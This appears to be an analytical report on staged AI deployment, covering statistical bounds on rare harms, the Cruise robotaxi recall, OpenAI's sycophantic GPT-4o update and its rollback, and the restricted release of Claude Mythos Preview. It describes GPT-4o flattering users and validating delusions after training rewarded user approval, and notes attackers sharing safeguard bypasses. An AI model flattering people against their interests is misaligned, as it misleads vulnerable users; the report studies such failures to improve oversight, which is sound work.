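For small *p*, the logarithm of (1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so *np* is about −ln 0.05, which is 3.0. Therefore

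p ≈ 3/n

If a stage of n uses causes no harm, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of harm per use is 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true chance were higher than 3/n, a stage of n uses would pass without harm less than 5 percent of the time.

One million sessions without harm are thus consistent with a rate of 3 per million. If the developer then expands to 100 million sessions, that rate would produce about 300 harmful events. The uneventful stage can't rule this out, though the true number may well be zero.

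The size of the pilot matters less here than how much larger the next stage is. A hundredfold expansion could still produce 300 events, whether the developer goes from 10,000 sessions to a million or from a million to 100 million. To bring that figure down to one, the next stage would have to be a third as large as the one before.

The calculation assumes that no harm occurred, but a developer usually knows only that nobody noticed any. If people notice one harmful event in ten, the bound of 3 per million applies only to the events they notice. The full rate could be 30 per million, which allows about 3,000 events in the next 100 million sessions. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when a small-scale test of a GPT-4o update gave misleadingly good results.

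The same multiplication works for failures testers have already seen. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled 9,000 responses per model across 90 prompts, estimated how often each model failed, and multiplied that rate by the number of queries expected in use. Models with similar benchmark scores could differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures.

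Whether 300 events are too many depends on how much harm each one does and how much the developer has agreed to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts frontier AI with industries that state the limit as a number. In U.S. aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are not rates, so a developer can't compare them with 3/n.

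### Confidence before the first stage

In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its driverless cars do no worse. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, cite a published figure of 275 million. If the company is already 90 percent confident that its cars are a hundred times safer than the target, the requirement falls to 69 million miles, which is still too far to drive before offering any rides.

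Companies can make a smaller claim, that the system is safe enough for the next stage. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. The Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights, but flight tests before certification might include only about a thousand. A thousand flights can't show that a type of aircraft will never have a software failure in its working life. Combined with evidence from development, they may be enough to support a claim that it will have none in its first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those six months pass without a failure, they help support the same claim for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

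Bishop and colleagues worked out how far each step can go. They start from a prior confidence *P*, the probability, judged before operation begins, that the system has no dangerous fault. The evidence for *P* comes from how carefully the developer built and checked the system. They assume nothing about how often a faulty system would fail and always take the worst case.

Their theorem guarantees a minimum chance that the next stage will pass without a mishap. That minimum depends only on *P* and on *k*, the size of the next stage as a multiple of everything so far. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system gets through the first stage quietly. After a quiet stage, Bayes' theorem gives

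chance of no mishap in the next stage = [P + (1 − P) xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) x]

and the guarantee is the lowest value this takes for any *x* between 0 and 1.

In one of their examples, *P* is 90 percent and the next stage is five times as large as all past operation. The chance of no mishap in that stage is then at least 94 percent. The worst case is a fault with a 69 percent chance of causing no mishap in the first stage, since a more frequent fault would probably have appeared already and a rarer one would probably not appear in the next stage either. A first stage without mishaps lowers the probability that such a fault exists from 10 to about 7 percent. If it does exist, it has an 84 percent chance of causing a mishap in the larger stage, so the overall chance of a mishap there is 84 percent of 7 percent, or about 6 percent.

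The table gives the prior confidence that a developer needs for a given result, according to their calculations.

| Next stage, as a multiple of past operation | To be 90% sure of no mishap | To be 95% sure | To be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An uneventful stage can provide much of the confidence needed for a small next step. A developer who initially gave the system a 50 percent chance of being free of faults can now be 95 percent sure that the next stage will also be uneventful, provided it is one-fifth the size of all past operation. If the next stage is a hundred times the size of past operation, the uneventful stage adds almost no confidence, and the developer can be 95 percent sure only after starting out about 95 percent sure that the system was free of faults.

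Growth also shortens the future period that past operation supports. With *k* at five and a constant fleet, a year without mishaps supports the next five years. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, the first year supports only about the next year and a half, because the larger fleet uses up the allowance faster. If the company then quadruples production after five years, the supported period drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover. A company can therefore limit its risk by limiting how fast it grows.

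Few people would believe that a car for ordinary roads has no dangerous fault, so Bishop and colleagues suggest starting from confidence in a weaker claim, that the car's accident rate is below some very small bound. In their example, a company is 80 percent confident that its car causes no more than one accident per 100 million kilometers, and it wants to be 90 percent sure that a trial will pass without an accident. Each stage can then include up to three times as much driving as all driving so far. One car could drive for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. After those 13 car-months, the nine cars could continue for another 4.3 months. The threefold limit is an approximation that holds for about the first million kilometers.

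They conclude that cautious expansion is "a substantially sound approach in the right circumstances". It probably works for the whole life of vehicles that do limited tasks in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine. For consumer cars on public roads, it works only for early operation. The approach requires that the system not change, or change only for the better, and that future use resemble past use. Summer driving is poor evidence about winter, and a single test car can't sample every region where the fleet will eventually run. The calculation also no longer applies after the first mishap, which destroys all the confidence built up before it.

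### Whether the assumptions hold for frontier models

The prior confidence is the hardest thing for an AI developer to supply, because it would have to come from the tests and expert judgments whose gaps staged deployment was supposed to cover. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) point out in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that such judgments can be badly wrong even in mature industries, citing the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. Their 2022 paper describes the first version of the control system for the Ariane 5 rocket, which was certain to destroy the rocket even though its engineers presumably had high prior confidence in it.

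Early users cause a different problem, because a vetted group is less likely than the public to attempt misuse. Suppose one in 100,000 public sessions comes from someone seeking help with a serious crime, compared with one in 100 million vetted sessions, and the model always helps. A million vetted sessions would have a 99 percent chance of including no such request. The next 100 million public sessions would include about 1,000, more than three times the upper limit of 300 that the rule of three would give based on the vetted sessions.

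A developer could fix this by choosing the first users at random from the public. In the example, a million such sessions would include about ten criminal requests, enough to reveal the problem if someone noticed them. But the model would have helped with those ten crimes. Vetting users reduces the harm during the first stage, but it reduces the evidence the stage provides about misuse by the same proportion. For the most dangerous functions, vetting is probably still the better choice, but a developer who vets users can't treat an uneventful pilot as evidence about the public.

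Attackers also learn from one another, which violates the assumption that uses are independent and have a constant chance of harm. Drivers don't learn from one car crash how to cause the next. Once somebody posts a way around a model's safeguards, every later attempt is more likely to cause harm, and the rate measured beforehand is no longer an upper bound. An attacker who finds such a method during a pilot also has a reason to keep it secret until the model can reach more targets.

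The model rarely stays the same between stages. Bishop and colleagues expected consumer cars to change so often that their calculation would apply only between upgrades. Strictly speaking, an AI developer who updates the model, adjusts its filters or connects it to new tools must start counting again from zero. Bishop and colleagues also warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate fluctuate without a lasting decline.

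Evidence from before a change keeps some value if there is good reason to think the change was for the better, but beyond a certain point, more of it adds little confidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that moves to an easier setting, where adverse conditions occur in 9 percent of scenarios instead of 14. The assessor starts with 80 percent confidence in the car's safety. After 200 scenarios without failure in the new setting, confidence is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9 percent, and adding more barely changes it. AI releases usually move into harder settings, with more tools and less familiar users, so their old evidence should count for less.

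Some hazards don't grow in proportion to use, so multiplying the rate of harm in a small pilot can't predict them. If harm arises when two AI agents interact badly, deploying a hundred times as many agents creates about 10,000 times as many pairs that could cause it. Other harms may occur only when a large share of a market or profession relies on the same model, so their rate in a small pilot is zero. Similarly, traffic changes as driverless cars become common. Bishop and colleagues thought this might make the roads safer, and they may be right, but there is no comparable reason to expect AI agents in general to become safer as they spread.

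Finally, the formula doesn't account for how severe a mishap would be. A 6 percent chance of a mishap in the next stage may be acceptable if it would injure a few people and the company would learn from it, but not if it could kill thousands. Suppose the developer has the same 90 percent prior confidence but wants the chance to be below one in ten million, the yearly limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case. By the formula, a million sessions without a mishap would then justify only two or three more. This is a worst-case guarantee and the real risk may be far lower, but the uneventful stage provides almost none of the evidence for that. And after a large enough catastrophe, there may be no later stage in which the company could apply what it learned.

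### What a quiet stage can catch

An uneventful stage is still good evidence against harms that are frequent, quickly visible and modest. If a model harmed someone in one session out of 10,000 and users could tell at once, a million ordinary sessions would produce about 100 cases, and missing them all by chance would be practically impossible. The harms must be modest because the developer learns of them only when they happen to the first users.

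Developers can also learn more from an uneventful stage than that nothing went wrong. A model may answer the same query safely on one try and harmfully on another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each query's probability of drawing out a harmful answer, took the ten highest values in a small test, and extended their trend to a larger number of queries. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Across two Claude models and their base versions, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time.

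The method Jones and colleagues propose could warn a developer before the first failure, which a count of failures can't do. But they assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that people trying to misuse the model don't adapt. The developer also has to name the behavior in advance, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, so the method can't be used for an unidentified hazard, where nobody knows which probability to measure.

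### The withdrawal of Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise, the driverless-car unit of General Motors, had one fault that appeared early and another that stayed hidden longer. The first came to light on 23 March 2023, when a car from its small fleet, operating without a driver, collided with a San Francisco city bus. Cruise began investigating immediately and told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, the next day, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023). Eleven days after the collision, it filed a recall report covering 300 units of its driving software.

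The second fault was in the software that controlled what a car did after a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

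Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted on 2 November, shows why limited operation hadn't exposed this fault. The software had contained the faulty part since October 2021. After three weeks of simulations and review of past driving, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If that is right, a million-mile pilot would have had a 1 to 10 percent chance of such a collision. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95 percent chance of at least one.

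Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, 24 days after the crash. By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had found the cars a danger to public safety and, as Fortune (2024) reported, revoked the company's license. Cruise recalled all 950 cars for a software update, which it first installed on test cars with human supervisors. In the harm model, the detection delay was close to zero because Cruise began investigating at once. Most of the avoidable exposure came from the response time. Cruise needed the three weeks to estimate how often the fault would recur, but it could have paused the cars before making that estimate.

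Regulators relied on Cruise's disclosures to detect problems. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, records that on 3 October the company gave NHTSA a video of the whole incident. The written report Cruise filed later that day covered events only up to the car's first stop, as did its ten-day report of 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November. NHTSA asserted that the company had known about it all along.

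The omission therefore didn't hide the dragging from NHTSA altogether, and the agency opened an investigation on 16 October, partly because of crash reports. But anyone relying on the written reports would have read about a crash that a human driver started and a robotaxi couldn't avoid, with no sign of a software fault. The count in the earlier example would miss a harmful event like this. California regulators may have learned even less from Cruise. According to CleanTechnica, a trade site, the video Cruise shared with them ended when the car first stopped.

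Such gaps are hard to correct statistically. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies records that count a safety monitor's failures without distinguishing needless interventions from missed dangers. It finds that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. An AI developer has the same problem if it logs only that a filter made an error, and not whether the filter blocked a harmless request or let a harmful one through.

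Cruise later added missing details to four other crash reports, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. It paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to report to NHTSA every 90 days on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. It also had to state the safety benchmarks it would need to meet before expanding, and those that would require it to cut back.

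## The GPT-4o update that was rolled back in April 2025

OpenAI responded faster than Cruise to a faulty release. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong or in trouble. Within about five days of starting the release, OpenAI recognized the fault and restored an earlier version. This is probably the clearest example of a completed rollback of a widely used AI model, because OpenAI controlled every copy and later published an unusually frank account of its mistakes. OpenAI had also tested the update on a small group of users before the release, and the results persuaded the company to go ahead.

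### How the update made the model sycophantic

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024. For each update, engineers train the model on examples of good responses and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

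The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users usually give a thumbs-down when an answer has a real fault, but they also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

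For a hypothetical example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If that weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, although the primary signal still favors honesty.

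Users soon posted examples. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had told a user that a joke business idea, selling excrement on a stick, was genius and had suggested investing $30,000 in it. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised the user's clarity and self-trust. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also encouraged anger and impulsive actions, and that this raised safety concerns about mental health and risky behavior.

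### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it, then monitored early use and feedback for two days |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognized the problem and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished restoring the earlier version |

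The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Changing it is faster than replacing a model, and OpenAI said the change reduced much of the harm. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. But Joanne Jang, who led work on the model's behavior, considered system prompts too blunt to control something as subtle as disagreeing politely. OpenAI therefore still had to replace the model, which it did over a day to keep the service stable.

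The detection delay was about three days from the start of the rollout. The response time was about two days, although users got partial relief within hours. Both figures exclude the earlier test on a small group, and OpenAI did not give the size of the group or the length of the test.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the problem, reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. If all of them had access to the update, and the rollout and rollback each proceeded evenly over one day, then each of those two days counts as half a day of full exposure. Adding the three days in between gives four full days, or 2 billion user-days of access, about 1.5 billion of them before the change to the system prompt. Not everyone with access used ChatGPT every day. If a third did, the updated model was in use on about 670 million user-days.

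If the small test had revealed the problem while only 1 percent of users had the update, the same delays would have produced 20 million user-days of exposure.

### Why the small test did not stop the release

OpenAI ran an A/B test, which, like a canary release, compares users of a new version with users of the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, describes how a candidate known inside the company as HH beat several others. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it each day.

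These results were accurate, but they measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, so the test partly measured whether the training had worked. If the model had learned to win approval through flattery, the flattery that made it unsafe would also raise its score.

A larger test would therefore not have helped much. The rule of three is not useful when harm can register as success in the test results. Testing the update on ten times as many users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked it. A longer test might have helped if users tired of the praise, but it could also have recorded more use by people who were becoming dependent on the model.

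Users complained almost immediately after the full release. CEO Sam Altman had announced the April update publicly, and users could compare screenshots. Someone who gets a strange answer in an A/B test has little reason to suspect a new version. Averaging the test results probably also hid the problem. If most people slightly prefer a flattering answer and a few find it alarming, the average result will support release, even though those few are the ones who will post about it.

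OpenAI's experts try each model before launch in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them had said that the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously, so outsiders can't fully check their account.

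On either account, sycophancy was already a known hazard. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, its published rules for model behavior discouraged it, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. But OpenAI had not found out how sycophantic this update was, because none of its release tests measured that. The case is a fairly easy test of staged deployment because the company knew what kind of fault to look for.

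A small first stage of deployment prevents harm only if the developer also has a signal that can reveal the hazard and a rule for acting on it. OpenAI had a small first stage, and its testers' unease was at least a weak signal, but no rule required the company to stop or investigate in response. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

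Some testers will dislike harmless changes, so a rule that let any uneasy tester block a release would block some updates needlessly. But OpenAI could have kept the update in the small group, without fully releasing or cancelling it, while people read a sample of the conversations and checked whether the testers were right. A few more days in the test would have delayed some improvements, but the company would have been far less likely to expose hundreds of millions of people to the fault.

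### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman had written that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. The company did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Problems had also begun before the April update. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The company began to look into the emails. At the time, its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress. The rollback replaced the April version with an earlier one that had drawn fewer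 public complaints.

The milder sycophancy that remained after the rollback may have done more total harm than the April update because it lasted longer. GPT-4o stayed the default model for another 100 days, until GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August. At 500 million users, that is 50 billion user-days, or 25 times the exposure to the April update. If GPT-4o did 4 percent as much harm per user-day over those 100 days as the update had, the total harm would be the same. Nobody has measured this ratio, and OpenAI may have reduced the sycophancy during that time. Still, a rollback can make users only as safe as they were with the earlier version, and a developer that restores the version from just before the complaints may keep part of the problem.

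The rollback also did not undo harm already done. Someone who had stopped taking medication or invested money on the model's advice would not learn from the restored model that the advice was bad unless they asked again. Researchers at Georgetown Law wanted to know how OpenAI had told users that some of their conversations raised safety concerns. A public blog post probably didn't reach many of the people who most needed to know.

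### Evidence of harm to users

The examples posted in April show how the model behaved but not how many people came to harm, and some of the examples came from people testing the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized, and three died. The investigation describes conversations over the spring and summer of 2025, so the April update, which lasted five days, can't account for all of these cases.

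A chatbot that agrees with a delusion can plausibly make it worse, and the conversations can show that it agreed. It is much harder to establish how often this happens. Reporters hear from people who had crises and rarely from similar people who used the same model without one, so the cases they collect can't be used to calculate a rate. Some of the people who had crises might have had them without ChatGPT.

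OpenAI's figures have a similar limit. After GPT-5's release, the company analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. Any service that large will have many users with these conditions, whatever its model does, so the figure indicates how many vulnerable people such a model can reach but not how many it has harmed. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have contributed, but people who were already lonely or distressed may also have used it more.

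Lawsuits provide more detail, though their claims are still allegations. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who claims that GPT-4o validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ, prolonged a manic episode and pushed him to attempt suicide. In another suit, the mother of Alice Carrier, a Canadian web developer, blames ChatGPT for her daughter's death on 2 July 2025. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times from January 2024 onward. Because these conversations began before GPT-4o existed and continued for two months after the rollback, the April update can't be the whole cause, even if the claims are true.

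An estimate that counts only users would leave out other people the model may have harmed. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, a woman alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former partner's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight U.S. states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The states cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The suits may reveal more internal records. Sycophantic answers probably worsened some people's crises, but nobody has yet shown how many crises they worsened or what share of those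 cases the April update caused.

### The attempt to retire GPT-4o

OpenAI next tried to remove GPT-4o altogether. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it moved existing ChatGPT conversations to the new model without a transition period (Willison, 2025). GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Users protested within hours, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. The next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again.

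OpenAI removed GPT-4o as a product decision, not an emergency safety measure, although GPT-5 was less sycophantic. It might have resisted the protest if it had withdrawn the model to stop a specific danger. But the episode shows the backlash a withdrawal can cause once people depend on a model. Altman told reporters that the company had learned a lesson about upgrading a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day, according to Fortune (2025). Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes him as saying that attachment to particular AI models seemed stronger than attachment to earlier technologies, and that it was a mistake to suddenly remove models people relied on in their work.

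Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the #keep4o protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users mourned it as a friend, and others complained that OpenAI had taken away their choice. Posts that described the change as forced were over three times as likely to appeal to rights, but only 31 posts used such strong language. The entire sample came from just 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag can't represent everyone who used the model.

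Users' attachment to a model makes it harder to withdraw for safety reasons. If a model harms people by telling them what they want to hear, some of those most at risk may also be the most determined to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) includes one researcher's warning that attachment is a safety concern because a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Not every objection is a symptom of harm, however. A writer whose working methods depend on one model has an ordinary reason to object, and someone who relies on it for comfort may suffer if it disappears overnight.

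OpenAI then tried a narrower restriction. From September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This let the company keep GPT-4o available while limiting its use where the risk seemed greatest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how the switching became another grievance for the protesters.

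In October, Altman announced a new version of ChatGPT that could have a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). The same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal to raise daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year. The company was again under pressure to make the model more likable, as it had been before the April update, though a developer may be able to make a model warm without making it sycophantic.

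On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. Wu collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August and March and found that the protest peaked around the February retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

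The protest delayed the retirement by 190 days but did not prevent it. After the first attempt, Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. The second attempt came with two weeks' notice and better replacements, which may have made it easier to carry out. Such notice is reasonable for a product people depend on, but if a company has to stop a dangerous model, giving two weeks' notice would delay its response by two weeks. Developers would do better to tell users in advance that the promise does not cover emergencies, and to have a substitute ready.

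### The changes OpenAI promised

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, improve its A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. For some releases, it planned an earlier "alpha" phase in which volunteers would give direct feedback.

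Some of these changes were soon visible in the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's main model did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT-4o on prompts designed to reveal sycophancy. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. OpenAI was now using a limited deployment to measure the fault that its April test had missed.

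Soon afterward, OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer and friendlier. In the notice, as quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on its developer forum, the company called the changes subtle and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI had failed to make this kind of announcement in April. In October, it added tests for emotional reliance to its baseline safety evaluations.

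All of these results come from OpenAI. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification. The new tests cover sycophancy and emotional reliance, which OpenAI now knows to look for. To catch a fault that its tests don't measure, OpenAI would have to keep its promise to block a release when testers have doubts, even if the A/B results are good. Outsiders can confirm this only if OpenAI discloses that it held back a release for that reason.

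## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: release to selected users

OpenAI tried out its GPT-4o update on ordinary users. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the first users of their most capable 2026 models more carefully, because they knew these models could break into well-protected software. They let selected organizations use that ability first, mainly for defense, and kept it from everyone else.

Limiting access to selected users can keep a known danger away from most people who would exploit it. How well it protects against dangers the developer hasn't found depends on what the developer withholds. Anthropic at first withheld all of Claude Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI withheld some functions of GPT-6 Astra and released the rest.

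### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had spent several weeks using the model to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's developers. The model found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost entirely without human guidance.

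One flaw had been in FFmpeg, a component that many programs use to handle video, for 16 years. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing it. The rule of three would put the chance of failure in another similar test below one in a million, but that bound offers no protection once a model can search for an input that triggers the flaw, as an attacker would.

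Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it had no safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on an upcoming Claude Opus model, which posed less risk. If a filter fails on the weaker model, the failure does less damage, but attackers also have less reason to look for the failure.

Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing, a program for securing critical software. The launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and other large technology companies, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that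 support open-source software.

Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If defenders repaired their software before then, attackers using those models would find less to exploit. The program therefore tried to reduce the damage from attacks that Anthropic could not stop, including attacks with models it did not control. Limiting the first stage of a release to a few users, or rolling a model back, cannot reduce that damage.

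### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

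Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. By then, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws and knew of patches for 75. It keeps a count of all the flaws it has reported to open-source projects, whatever their severity. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, recorded the count on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) published the later figures.

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported | Flaws patched | Share patched | Not yet patched |
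|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled while the number of unpatched ones tripled. At the average pace since May, about three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check and some may be false alarms. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released without an announcement. However, a flaw counts as patched once a fix is released, even if users haven't installed it. The figures also cover flaws found by all Claude models, so they can't measure what Mythos Preview alone achieved.

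In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected outsiders to trust data it would not release. Anthropic explained at the time that most of the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw remained and that maintainers were overloaded. The November figures suggest that the overload mattered more, since many of the reports were months old by then. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

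Anthropic partly addresses the problem of trust by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding before it can safely reveal the details. Outsiders can later use the fingerprint to check that the company did not alter the finding, but they still have to take its word for the seriousness of the flaws it hasn't revealed.

Companies patch their own code faster than volunteers patch the software they maintain. In three weeks, businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public, patched more than 2,100 flaws. When a flaw is found in volunteer-maintained software, someone must still confirm it, write a patch and persuade users to install it. The head start protects users from that flaw only once they have installed the patch.

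The first stage of a release must last longer than hazards take to detect, and one meant to give defenders a head start must also last longer than flaws take to repair. Giving a few organizations more time with the model does little to speed up repairs when maintainers' limited attention is what delays them. Anthropic recognized this and began moving its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August it set up a fund with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

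### Unauthorized access through a vendor

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it was announced, and had used it regularly since. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an outside contractor.

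Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, the computer systems an outside supplier uses for its work with the company. It said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's core systems. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity.

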